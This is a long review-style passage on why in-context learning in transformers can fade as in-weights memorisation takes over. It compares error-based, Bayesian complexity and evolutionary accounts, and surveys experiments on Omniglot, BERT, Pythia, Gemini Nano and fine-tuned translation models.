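A network can't observe its error on future data, so it can't set the gate directly. But each new training sequence tests the network, because it predicts the answer before learning from it. Bryan Chan and colleagues use this to prove that the model's average loss approaches that of the better predictor. The proof requires the regret of both the gate and the in-weights predictor to grow more slowly than the number of training steps. Regret is the total loss during training minus the loss of the best fixed setting in hindsight.

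The proof's bound on the gate's regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of distinct sequences and the number of steps. In a task like Omniglot, nearly every sequence is new, so the bound grows as fast as the number of steps and guarantees nothing. Bryan Chan and colleagues say that continuous inputs require a gate with a limited number of parameters. Such a gate can't treat every sequence separately, so what it learns from some sequences affects its choice on others.

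Taken literally, the model implies that in-context learning should never fade on characters the network has not seen, because the in-weights error on them never falls. But the standard in-context test normally uses unseen characters, and scores on it fell in work from 2023. Bryan Chan and colleagues offer a possible explanation in an appendix. If the gate has to vary smoothly between similar inputs, then shifting towards the weights on items they answer better can also shift it towards the weights on similar items.

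The main version of the proof also leaves out the difficulty of learning the in-context predictor, even though the circuit studies found that induction heads form slowly. The model can therefore predict when in-weights learning should replace in-context learning, but not when in-context learning should appear.

### Tests on common and rare classes

To test the model, Bryan Chan and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on noisy vectors from five common and five rare classes. The common classes supplied 90% of the queries. Each context had one item-label pair, which came from the query's class in 90% of the sequences. They estimated the error of each solution by training two more transformers, one only on contexts that included the query's class and the other only on contexts that didn't. They varied the number of distinct training sequences from 64 to about a million.

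With more data, the network trained for in-weights learning caught up with the one trained for in-context learning, and at about that point the main transformer stopped following the context. This happened with less data for common classes than for rare ones, so at intermediate amounts of data the transformer gave the stored label for common items and the context's label for rare ones.

This is direct evidence that one network can use in-weights learning for common classes and in-context learning for rare ones, which the 2022 tests could not provide. This test scored common and rare classes separately, using context labels that conflicted with the stored ones. A similar split appeared on Omniglot, where the transformer followed the context for many of the 1,603 rare characters early in training but never for the 20 common ones.

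Other changes to the data had the expected effects. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning took more data to fade, but it was also harder to start. When the vectors were noisy enough, the in-weights network never caught up and in-context learning didn't fade. A recurrent network showed similar trends, so the choice between solutions doesn't seem to depend on attention.

In the model, label noise favours copying from the context only when the context and the query share the same noise. Suppose an item has its usual label 90% of the time and one other label 10% of the time. A network that outputs the stored usual label is wrong 10% of the time. If the labels in the context and the query's label vary independently, copying from one example is wrong 18% of the time, because it fails whenever exactly one of the two labels is the unusual one. If the item keeps the same label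 throughout the sequence, copying is never wrong. This was the case in the 2022 experiments with several labels per character.

One Omniglot result contradicts the model. With very noisy images, the in-weights network never had a lower error than the in-context network, but the main transformer still lost in-context learning as the amount of data increased. Inaccurate error estimates may partly explain this, since a network trained only on relevant contexts may memorize instead of copying, but the same problem weakens the comparisons that support the model. The model also makes no clear prediction when both solutions reach zero error, as they did in the long runs where in-context learning persisted or only partly declined.

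### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a choice made once for the whole network instead of separately for each item. They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as optimal adaptation to the data under given limits. They train networks on K tasks drawn from a wider distribution. A memorizing predictor, M, treats every sequence as coming from one of the K training tasks, while a generalizing predictor, G, allows for any task in the wider distribution.

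| Task family | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and Urns: predict the next ball drawn from an urn | infers which training urn produced the sequence and uses its stored probabilities | counts each type of ball so far and adds one |
| Linear regression | averages the stored coefficients, weighted by how well they fit | ridge regression |
| Binary classification of noisy items | compares the query with stored items and gives their labels | compares the query with items in the context and copies their labels |

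The memorizing predictor ignores the context only in classification, where it behaves like in-weights learning on Omniglot. In the other two families, it uses the context to identify a stored task.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if the network were doing Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. It starts with a preference for the simpler one and updates this preference according to how well each predicts the data. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

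$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-a}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\left(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here L_G and L_M are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks, and C_G and C_M are their complexities. The first term is the evidence for memorizing. It grows with N because the memorizing predictor nearly always has the lower loss, but more slowly than N, because the account assumes that networks use their data inefficiently. The second term is the initial preference for simplicity. The network's predictions are then a mixture:

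$$p\,M + (1-p)\,G, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's Python code and its stored data with four compression programs and used the size of the smallest file as an estimate. The memorizing predictor's file grows with K because the predictor has to store more tasks, while the generalizing predictor's file stays the same size.

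### How the formula explains fading

In another invented example, a is 0.5, γ is 1, memorizing has a loss advantage of 0.1, and the complexity term is 20. The log odds are then 0.1√N − 20, which is zero at 40,000 steps and favors memorizing after that.

| Training steps | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on memorizing | under 0.01% | 6% | 50% | 91% | over 99.99% |

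The network generalizes at first because the simpler solution starts with an advantage. It memorizes later because evidence for memorization keeps accumulating while the complexity term stays fixed. In-context learning fades for the same reason. The shift takes a fairly small part of training, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that behaviour changed fastest near the point where the odds between the two solutions are even.

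More tasks delay the shift by making the memorizing predictor more complex and by reducing its advantage in loss, because many stored tasks together resemble the wider distribution. In the example, doubling the complexity term and halving the advantage would move the crossing from 40,000 steps to 640,000. If the advantage shrank to zero, the network would never switch.

### How well the formula fits

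The researchers trained networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks and fitted only a, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of number of tasks and training time. They repeated this for 72 settings that differed in task family, context length, number of dimensions or width of the MLP blocks, with 11 training runs in each. The formula's predictions closely matched the networks' predictions, including on the remaining 20%. The mean R² was 0.97 for regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for Balls and Urns.

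They also placed each network on a scale from 0, where its predictions match the generalizing predictor, to 1, where they match the memorizing one. These positions correlated with the formula's p at 0.98 or above in all three families, even though the researchers had not fitted the formula to these positions. The formula uses only three numbers to cover hundreds of combinations in each setting, so this is strong evidence that a trade-off of roughly this form describes the networks' behavior. Removing either exponent made the fit worse.

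The fitted value of β fell as the researchers widened the MLP blocks, so wider networks had a weaker complexity penalty and memorized more. Widening the residual stream had the opposite effect in the 2023 Omniglot runs, perhaps because both solutions share the stream.

### The threshold in regression

The Bayesian account also suggests another interpretation of the regression threshold. Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the memorizing predictor is the best Bayesian answer for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether behaviour counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and that with a preference for simplicity, ridge regression can be the Bayesian answer despite its higher training loss.

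They also dispute the claim that, with enough tasks, further training only moves a network towards ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors but approached the memorizing one faster. They expect such networks to move away from ridge regression eventually, but they are extrapolating from 100,000 training steps and from far fewer tasks than the 16,000 to 32,000 at which Raventós and colleagues found the threshold for their larger network. Under the formula, the switch can take longer than any practical training run, so for most purposes the two descriptions are hard to tell apart.

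More specifically, the theory predicts that the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than in proportion to K. This held on Balls and Urns, where training ran for up to 10 million steps on 512 urns, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve. In Raventós and colleagues' small regression network, the turning point grew only as about K^0.47. But they timed when the network began to move away from ridge regression, which can happen long before it is equally close to both predictors.

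### Where the Bayesian account is weakest

The formula doesn't apply at the start of training, because it would imply that an untrained network already generalizes perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network reasonably well, a point they choose by a rule of thumb. Like the error-based model, their account doesn't explain how in-context learning forms.

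The complexity measure is a more serious problem, because a short Python program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to implement. In classification with 16-dimensional items, the networks memorized small sets of pairs more readily than the formula predicted. The researchers could fit the results in these three settings well only by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five, which they acknowledge shows a limitation of the measure. Because of this adjustment, the formula's success is not independent evidence that file size captures what is simple for a network.

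Training details also affect the outcome more than the formula predicts. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped short of full memorization. Lowering the rate during training brought them closer to the predicted behavior, but in one regression setting this depended on whether warmup lasted 500 or 5,000 steps.

Finally, the formula compares only two predictors, and other tasks have more. Wurgaft and colleagues cite experiments by Park and colleagues (2024) in which transformers trained on a mixture of Markov chains moved between four predictors. A network can either recall the training chains or work from the current sequence alone, and in both cases it can use either how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another. Park and colleagues also described their networks as mixtures of predictors, but fitted the proportions separately for every combination of number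 of tasks and training time. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula to extend to all four predictors but have not tested this.

### Stable surroundings and reliable cues

*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan), the ICLR 2026 version of *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compares in-context learning to plasticity in biology and in-weights learning to genetic change. An example of plasticity is that water fleas grow a protective helmet and tail spine only when they detect chemicals released by predators. Plasticity is useful when conditions vary and a reliable cue shows which condition holds. When conditions stay the same for many generations, selection can fix a trait so that it appears without the cue. The paper predicts that stable tasks favour in-weights learning and that reliable examples favour in-context learning.

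In the Omniglot experiments, each of the 1,623 characters had one of two labels. Each context contained two labelled characters, one of them from the query's class. The reliability of the cues depended on the probability that a label in the context was correct. Stability depended on the probability that a character kept its label from one training step to the next. A stability of 0 means each label is equally likely to change or stay at every step, and 1 means labels never change.

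In the second task, the network had to predict a point on a sine wave from ten examples. Ku and colleagues controlled reliability by adding noise to the examples, and stability by changing how similar the wave's height and phase were from one step to the next. They trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps and evaluated them with the S_ICL score described earlier, where higher values mean more reliance on the context.

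Both predictions held at the end of training. Networks relied on context when tasks changed often and the examples were reliable, and the preference for context fell steeply as stability approached 1. (One heading in the paper gives this result the wrong way round, but the text below it and the conference slides agree that stable environments favour in-weights learning.)

The steep fall on Omniglot makes sense given how often each character is the query, which is about once every 13 steps with 128 queries per step.

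| Stability | Average steps between label changes | Queries per character between changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 16 |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 158 |
| 1 | labels never change | 3,900 in the whole run |

Even at a stability of 0.95, a character appears only about three times before its label changes, so storing the label is nearly useless. Stability determines how many times a stored label is useful, so the evolutionary prediction agrees with the error-based one here.

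On the sine task, raising stability also narrows the range of waves, because Ku and colleagues computed each new wave by averaging the previous one with a fresh random draw. At a stability of 0.8, the spread in height and phase is about a third of its original size. A network could then do fairly well by always predicting the average wave. Some of the effect of stability on this task may therefore come from the waves being less varied rather than changing more slowly.

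### When in-weights learning comes first

The two tasks also differed in the order of learning. On Omniglot with fixed labels, networks relied on the context early and gradually shifted to relying on their weights, as in the 2023 runs. On the sine task at a stability of 0.8, they relied on their weights first and the context later, especially when the examples had little noise.

Ku and colleagues explain the order by how hard each solution is to learn. On Omniglot, memorizing requires a network to store 1,623 labels, whereas copying a label from the context only requires matching the query to one of two drawings. A single sine wave is easy to store, but working out a new one from ten points requires the network to perform a form of regression in one forward pass.

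They measure this cost by prequential code length, which adds up the loss on each example before the network has learned from it:

$$\text{cost} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid x_t;\,\theta_{t-1})$$

Here θ_{t−1} stands for the weights after the earlier examples. If we count the average loss once per step, a hypothetical network that guesses between two labels for 2,000 steps and is then perfect accumulates a loss of about 1,390. One that guesses for 10,000 steps accumulates about 6,930. This total loss is the area under the loss curve, so it is higher for a solution that takes longer to learn, even if that solution ends up just as accurate.

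To measure how hard each solution is to learn, Ku and colleagues trained networks under conditions that favour only one of them. For in-context learning, the tasks changed completely at every step and the examples were fully reliable. For in-weights learning, the task never changed and the examples were useless or very noisy. In-context learning was easier on Omniglot, and in-weights learning was easier on the sine task. In both cases, the easier solution came first.

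They then made memorizing easier on Omniglot by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with stability at 0.999 and context labels correct 95% of the time. The network trained on all the characters relied on context throughout. The one trained on 100 characters clearly relied on its weights at first, with S_ICL below 0.2, and switched to context later. This is the best evidence for the account, because making the labels easier to memorize reversed the order within one task. It also agrees with the finding in *Invariant Learning Dynamics* that in-weights learning comes first when a few pairs are very common.

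The later shift towards using the context is harder to explain. With 100 characters, each one appears about 2,560 times between label changes, which should give the network time to store the new label, while copying from the context gives the wrong label 5% of the time. If lower error determined which solution the network used, it might have relied on its weights throughout. The shift may have happened because the learning rate fell towards zero during training, so that late in the run the network could no longer update its stored labels quickly enough when they changed. A run with a constant learning rate could test this.

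### What the cost measure leaves open

Code length shows how hard a solution is to learn only after someone has trained a network to learn it, so it can't predict from the task alone the order in which solutions will appear. The difficulty can also change when the two solutions develop together. In the 2025 coopetition experiments, in-context learning formed faster alongside the hybrid solution, so measuring it separately would have overstated its difficulty.

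For the sine task, the sum uses squared errors, which are related to code length but not equal to it. Also, one setting uses the same wave throughout while the other uses a new wave at every step, so some of the difference in summed error reflects how varied the tasks were.

Ku and colleagues call the preference at the end of 50,000 steps asymptotic, but the 2023 experiments give reason to doubt this. With perfectly reliable labels in the context and a fixed mapping, Ku and colleagues' Omniglot networks still preferred the context at the end of training. They suggest that keeping in-context learning has very little downside for a transformer, or that memorizing is too hard to learn. But the networks may not have trained for long enough. Each character had been the query only about 3,900 times, and in the standard 2023 setup, in-context accuracy was still not falling after about 10,000 queries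 per character.

### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts predict that more classes favour in-context learning, and that in-context learning fades when memorizing eventually gives better predictions. Their predictions differ in other cases.

| Case | Error on each item | Loss and complexity | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and rare items in one network | weights for common items, context for rare ones | the same mixture for all items | no specific prediction |
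| Both solutions reach the same loss | no clear prediction | the simpler one stays | the one that is cheaper to learn stays |
| Induction heads form more slowly, with the same final loss | no effect | no effect, unless the fitted constants change | in-weights learning is more likely to come first |
| In-weights learning first, context later | not expected from more data on fixed labels | possible if memorizing is simpler but fits worse | expected if memorizing is cheaper to learn |

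The evidence on common and rare items favours the error-based model, since Bryan Chan and colleagues directly observed the division between them. The Bayesian formula might apply separately to groups of items, but Wurgaft and colleagues used only equally common tasks and did not test this.

Learning speed also matters, as Gibson and colleagues showed by slowing the formation of the induction head. A theory based on error after training or program length can't explain their result unless it also includes how hard each solution is to learn. Ku and colleagues include this difficulty, but they have to measure it by training.

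The sine task doesn't separate the Bayesian account from the evolutionary one as clearly. Storing a single average wave is simpler than regression but fits changing waves less well, so both terms in the Bayesian formula would change sign. The network would start with the stored wave and rely more on the context as evidence accumulated. However, the published formula assumes a fixed set of training tasks, so it would need some adaptation.

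In-context learning lasted when the context contained exact copies of the query, which fits both accounts because copying may have been both simpler and easier to learn than memorizing. Raising the learning rate of the weights that store labels could help separate the accounts by making memorizing easier to learn without making it simpler. If both solutions could still reach the same loss, the complexity account would predict that the network ends up copying, whereas the account based on ease of learning would predict that it memorizes and continues to do so.

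## Evidence from natural text and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks and from training sequences that researchers designed. To look for the same patterns in models trained on ordinary text, researchers have tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training) and have trained finished models further on chosen examples. In both kinds of study, models lost particular forms of in-context learning. However, none of the checkpoint studies shows a general decline over a large language model's pretraining, its long initial training on text.

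### Familiar and unfamiliar words

The closest parallel to the Omniglot runs comes from *Dual Process Learning*, in which Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They used checkpoints from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained on books and English Wikipedia from different random starting weights.

One study tested whether a language model's internal vectors distinguish nouns from adjectives. A model can tell nouns from adjectives by the word itself or by its place in the sentence. For example, "green" is usually an adjective, but it is a noun in "They met on the village green".

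A language model stores an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, so a familiar word brings information from the weights into any task. Anand and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of in-context learning (ICL). Structural ICL still works after researchers replace one or more token embeddings with random vectors. Conditional ICL works when the embeddings are intact, but it may depend on what they contain. The Omniglot test on unseen characters falls between the two, because the image network has learned to turn any character, even a new one, into a useful vector.

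For each checkpoint and layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's vectors for ordinary sentences with grammatical labels. They then applied the probe to short test sentences.

| Test sentence | Answer from the words | Answer from their positions |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is happy | "dog" is the noun | "dog" is the noun |
| The happy is dog | "dog" is the noun | "happy" is the noun |
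| The [random vector] is [random vector] | guess | the first is the noun |

Structural ICL faded quickly. Accuracy on random vectors rose sharply early in training, then dropped to chance by the end. Conditional ICL declined over a much longer period. It was measured as the advantage of a probe on layer 7, which has access to the context, over a probe on the embeddings, which does not. This advantage shrank to almost nothing, and it shrank faster for the 1,500 most common nouns and adjectives than for the 1,500 least common. On sentences like "The happy is dog", the probe increasingly classified words by identity rather than position.

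The evidence for a decline in conditional ICL is weaker than it looks. If the embeddings alone identify 99% of nouns correctly, context can add at most one percentage point. The switched sentences avoid this ceiling, but the probe was trained on normal sentences, in which identity and position nearly always agree. The probe could have relied on identity because identity became easier to decode, even if the model's vectors still contained the position. BERT also continued to need several layers for properties that depend on relations between words, such as their distance in the sentence's grammatical structure.

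### Syllogisms with an unseen word

Anand and colleagues also tested a model that generates text, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. They gave it syllogisms of this form:

All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …

The score compares the probability of the correct answer, Z, with that of Y. When all three terms were single letters, accuracy kept improving and became nearly perfect. When X was a token the model had never seen, accuracy rose early in training and later fell below 50%.

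This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing transience during the pretraining of a large language model, but it applies only to unseen tokens. A model that could do nothing with an unseen token should score about 50%. A score well below that means the model systematically chooses Y, as an induction head would by finding the earlier "X are" and copying the next word. The model might also favour Y because it appears twice in the premises. The fall in accuracy may therefore mean that the model stopped making the logical step for unseen tokens but still used the context in a simpler way. Asking it to repeat a sequence that contains an unseen token would help distinguish these possibilities.

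### Resetting the embeddings during training

To find out why structural ICL fades and how to keep it, Anand and colleagues trained a six-layer BERT-style network on an artificial language with 10,000 words. Each example contained a sentence such as "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", followed by one of its words as a query. If the query was a noun, the network had to output a pattern such as "happy dog dog", and if it was an adjective, "happy happy happy". The network therefore had to classify the query as a noun or an adjective and then copy words from the sentence.

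A tenth of the words could be either a noun or an adjective. A network that relied only on stored word classes would be wrong on half of these, which limits its accuracy to 95%. This small advantage for context was necessary, because no in-context solution emerged when every word had a fixed class.

Structural ICL appeared early and then vanished at every Zipf exponent tested. Conditional ICL usually lasted, with the network relying more on its weights for common words and more on context for rare ones. But at an exponent of 1.5, the network also failed on the rarest words, which had appeared so seldom that their embeddings were little better than random.

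During ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from the random vectors used at the start of training. Structural ICL disappeared at about the time this separation became detectable. This suggests that the later layers had come to rely on information about a word's class in its embedding, which a random vector does not contain.

The remedy builds on active forgetting, a method that Chen and colleagues (2024) developed to help models learn new languages. Training replaces all the embeddings with new random vectors every 1,000 steps and leaves the other weights alone. Each reset erases the information in the embeddings, so the network can't depend on it. Structural ICL lasted with these resets, but the network stored nothing about individual words. Anand and colleagues therefore introduced temporary forgetting, which stops the resets after an initial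 period and lets the embeddings develop normally.

| Training, with a Zipf exponent of 1.5 | Unseen words | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | fails | mostly fails | uses the weights |
| Resets throughout | nearly perfect | uses context | uses context |
| Resets only at first | nearly perfect | uses context | uses the weights |

Temporary forgetting produced the division between common and rare items that earlier experiments had found only under some conditions. It worked at every exponent of 1 or above that the researchers tested, although they tuned the reset schedule for each one. When they stopped the resets too early, structural ICL only sometimes survived.

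Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1, by contrast, made almost no difference to the failure on rare and unseen words, although weight decay had preserved in-context learning in the 2023 Omniglot runs. This was a single increase in one small network, so stronger weight decay might still help.

The researchers then adapted the method to a language model that had already been trained, GPT-2 large. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings at each step and then restoring the original embeddings. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with familiar tokens barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance.

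The fine-tuning text was not made up of syllogisms, so the model had not simply practised the test. The large gain after so little training suggests that the model already had most of the necessary mechanism and only had to learn to apply it to unfamiliar vectors. The study did not include resets during the pretraining of a large model, so any drawbacks at that scale are unknown.

### When the prompt contradicts a memorized fact

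Bryan Chan and colleagues, whose theory of choosing by expected error appears in the previous section, also tested a language model with a conflict like the one in the flip test. They used Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on eight questions about where a person lives. Four used real names and cities, and four used invented ones. The questions contained no clues to the answers, so the model had to memorize each answer.

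After fine-tuning, the model recalled all four real cities and two of the four invented ones. The researchers then put a contradictory statement before each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", where Kjheergg is another invented city. The original model always answered Kjheergg. The table gives the fine-tuned model's answers for seven of the names, with probabilities calculated from the published log-probabilities.

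| Name | City in the fine-tuning data | Recalled without context? | Answer after the contradiction | Probability of Kjheergg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitlyn | Kingston | yes | Kingston | 8% |
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | yes | Qtbnaaa | under 0.0001% |
| Cxx1h | Lkkl | yes | Kxxh | 16% |
| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | yes | Kjheergg | 96% |
| Liz | London | yes | Kjheergg | 93% |
| Vzbiik | Plooqujhd | no | Kjheergg | 74% |
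| Mmojkr | Nwops | no | Kjheergg | 96% |

The model ranked the memorized city above the one in the context only for names whose city it could recall, and not always then. When the city in the context ranked higher, the memorized city was still more likely than in the original model, but the increase could be tiny in absolute terms. For Liz, London became about 600 times as likely, but its probability was only about one in 90 million.

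Small changes to the prompt affected the model's answers. When the prompt named a well-known city, Toronto, the model nearly always answered Toronto, although it still placed Wiesa, the eighth name, in Warsaw. Adding a sentence about the weather made the memorized cities much less likely, so the stored answers seem to have depended partly on the exact form of the question. Some answers combined information from the prompt and the weights. When the prompt said that the person lived in England, the model nearly always answered London, a city it had to supply from its weights.

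Bryan Chan and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can be transient in real language models. Their experiment shows that memorizing a fact can override a prompt that the model previously followed. But it involved fine-tuning on eight facts, whereas transience on Omniglot occurred within one continuous training run. Fine-tuning on questions without context may also have trained the model to ignore the context for this kind of question, regardless of the name. The answer "Kxxh", which is neither the stored city nor the one in the prompt, suggests that fine-tuning also did some general damage. Asking about names that were not in the fine-tuning data would show how much of the effect comes from memorizing particular facts.

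The experiment also didn't vary how often each fact appeared, so it doesn't show whether a fact's frequency determines if the model relies on its weights or on the context. Models tended to rely on their weights for common items and on the context for rare ones, both in the artificial language of Anand and colleagues and in the small transformers that Bryan Chan and colleagues trained on common and rare classes. The Toronto result suggests that another kind of frequency matters in language models, namely how familiar the answer in the prompt is. An experiment could separate the two by independently varying how often a fact appears in training and how common the contradictory answer is.

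Model size may also matter. Bryan Chan and colleagues cite experiments by Wei and colleagues (2023) in which examples with reversed labels could override what large models had learned, while the results for models about the size of Gemini Nano were inconclusive.

### Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt

Developers can try to preserve in-context learning by placing solved examples before each fine-tuning question. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, found that the effect depends on how closely those examples resemble the question. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly to translate from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German, and compared three ways of choosing up to five examples:

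- Random contexts contain examples chosen without regard to the question.
- Similar contexts contain the examples that most resemble the question.
- Contrastive contexts are a mixture. Some are random, some are similar, and some contain one example chosen for its similarity among random ones. The researchers also replaced an example in some of the random and similar contexts with a paraphrase of the question and its correct answer.

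Models trained with random contexts gained almost nothing when a test prompt included a closely related example, and they did worse on such prompts than models fine-tuned with no examples in the context. Models trained with similar contexts translated less well when the prompt contained nothing close to the question. Models trained with contrastive contexts did well however similar the examples were to the question.

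Malu and colleagues also followed three scores during fine-tuning. The in-weights score measures how similar a model's output with random examples is to its output with none. For the in-context score, the prompt includes a paraphrase of the question with the correct translation. If x* is the question, ŷ the model's output, and x_j and y_j the examples and their translations, the score is the average of

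$$\frac{\sum_j \mathcal{K}(x_*, x_j)\,\mathrm{sim}(\hat{y}, y_j)}{\sum_i \mathcal{K}(x_*, x_i)}$$

where K measures the similarity of two inputs and sim the similarity of two outputs. The score is high when the output resembles the translations of the most relevant examples. For the copying score, the researchers shuffled the translations so that none matched its source sentence, and measured how closely the output resembled a translation other than the one now attached to the paraphrase.

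| Training contexts | In-weights score | In-context score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | rises | falls steadily | falls |
| Similar | lowest | steady or rising | highest |
| Contrastive | rises, slightly behind random | steady or rising | falls |

The fall in the in-context score is convincing because a model that learns to translate better from its weights should produce something closer to the correct translation in the prompt, which would raise the score. The other two scores are harder to interpret. A model that ignores its context gets a high in-weights score even if its translations are poor. The shuffled prompt still contains the correct translation next to the wrong sentence, so a model that recognizes and uses it gets a high copying score without copying blindly. Malu and colleagues treat the shuffled prompt as a stress test, not as a measure of normal behaviour.

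These results resemble the effect of P(bursty) on Omniglot, with random contexts acting like non-bursty sequences and similar contexts more like bursty ones. Unlike the Omniglot models, the language models could already learn in context before fine-tuning, so training with unhelpful contexts removed that ability.

Part of the advantage of contrastive contexts may come from practice with paraphrases, which appeared in training and in one of the four test conditions. Without the paraphrases, accuracy fell on questions with a very close match in the prompt. Similar contexts were also no longer weaker on database queries, where the researchers had so few examples to choose from that the "similar" contexts were often nearly random.

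### In-context learning across pretraining checkpoints

Fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning, but it is short and specialized compared with pretraining. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested eight pretraining checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Few-shot accuracy, measured with ten worked examples in the prompt, began to improve when induction heads appeared, at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and rose gradually through the rest of training.

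The induction heads did not account for most of this accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate. To identify these heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The researchers then disabled either function-vector heads or induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on 19 language tasks. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also seemed to matter, but some of those heads were also function-vector heads. When the researchers left the strongest function-vector heads in place, disabling induction heads hurt models above 1 billion parameters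 about as little as disabling random heads.

This is partly because the answer is not in the prompt, as it is in the Omniglot task, so the model has to infer the task from the examples and get the answer from its weights. However, Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, which compares the loss on late and early tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected this measure more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

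Function-vector heads became strong from about step 16,000, much later than induction heads. Many had first behaved as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No heads changed in the opposite direction. Individual heads in language models can therefore lose their induction behaviour, as the Omniglot networks did, but these heads gained another way of using the context. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help the more complex function-vector heads to form, but they did not test this by removing induction heads during training.

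Few-shot accuracy can rise even if a model relies less on context, because growing knowledge in the weights also improves its answers. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, avoided this problem by testing models on random sequences. A typical prompt contained ten random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first ten again. The model had to produce the target, which it could not have memorized during training. At the end of pretraining, every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters was right at least 98% of the time on prompts of this form, compared with 52% for the 160-million-parameter model and 5% for the 70-million-parameter model.

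However, copying was less accurate for rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated a token's frequency from its position in the model's vocabulary list, where common tokens tend to come first. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between list position and accuracy was −0.76. That model learned to copy common tokens first, between training steps 512 and 1,000. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed by steps 2,000 to 4,000 but did not close.

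This seems to conflict with the finding that Pythia got worse at syllogisms with unseen tokens. The two results are compatible if even rare tokens appear often enough in training to get usable embeddings, while unseen tokens never get them. The results may also differ because syllogisms require more than copying.

### Does in-context learning fade during pretraining?

None of these studies shows in-context learning as a whole declining over the full pretraining of a large language model. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy rose throughout pretraining, and by the end all but the smallest models copied random tokens nearly perfectly. The clear declines were on unseen tokens, in the part-of-speech tests on BERT, and in fine-tuning.

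The results don't rule out a subtler loss of in-context learning. Copying random tokens tests a model's ability to use context, not its preference for context over memorized answers, because random tokens have no memorized answer. On Omniglot, this preference began to fall before the ability did. A more direct test would give successive checkpoints prompts that contradict facts whose frequency in the training data is known, and measure how often the model's answer follows the prompt.

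Several features of language-model training could explain why a general decline has not appeared. The checkpoint studies cannot show which of these features are responsible, because they used models that others had already trained and so could not vary the data or training settings.

One possible explanation is the long tail of rare words and facts. A model stores these slowly, so context remains useful for them. The small-network experiments support this explanation, as does the slower decline for rare words in BERT. But Niu and colleagues found that models copy rare tokens less well, so the items for which context should be most useful are also harder to copy.

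Language models may also retain in-context learning because they see mostly new text at every training step. New text should help only if it keeps introducing associations that the weights do not yet contain, because nearly every sequence in the 2023 Omniglot runs was also new and in-context learning still faded.

Weight decay preserved in-context learning in some small networks and caused it to fade in others, so its effect on a language model is hard to predict. Anand and colleagues tested weight decay in an artificial language, but only for structural in-context learning, which weight decay did not preserve.

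The explanation with the most direct support is that many documents cannot be predicted well without context. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that models must learn to adapt to context when their training sequences come from sources with different statistics. Suppose that half of all documents spell a word "colour" and the other half "color". The first time the word appears, a model that can't tell which kind of document it is reading has an average loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. After that, it can use the earlier spelling to reduce the loss almost to zero. The model needs context to do this because its weights can store both spellings but not which one the current document uses.

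This removes the condition that allowed in-context learning to fade on Omniglot, where labels were fixed and a network could eventually answer every training query from its weights. Riechers and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data, but the fine-tuning results of Malu and colleagues point the same way in real language models. In-context learning declined when the examples in the prompt were unhelpful and lasted when some were relevant. To test the explanation for pretraining, researchers could train matched models on text in its original order and on text with unrelated sentences shuffled together, then track both with the same in-context tests.
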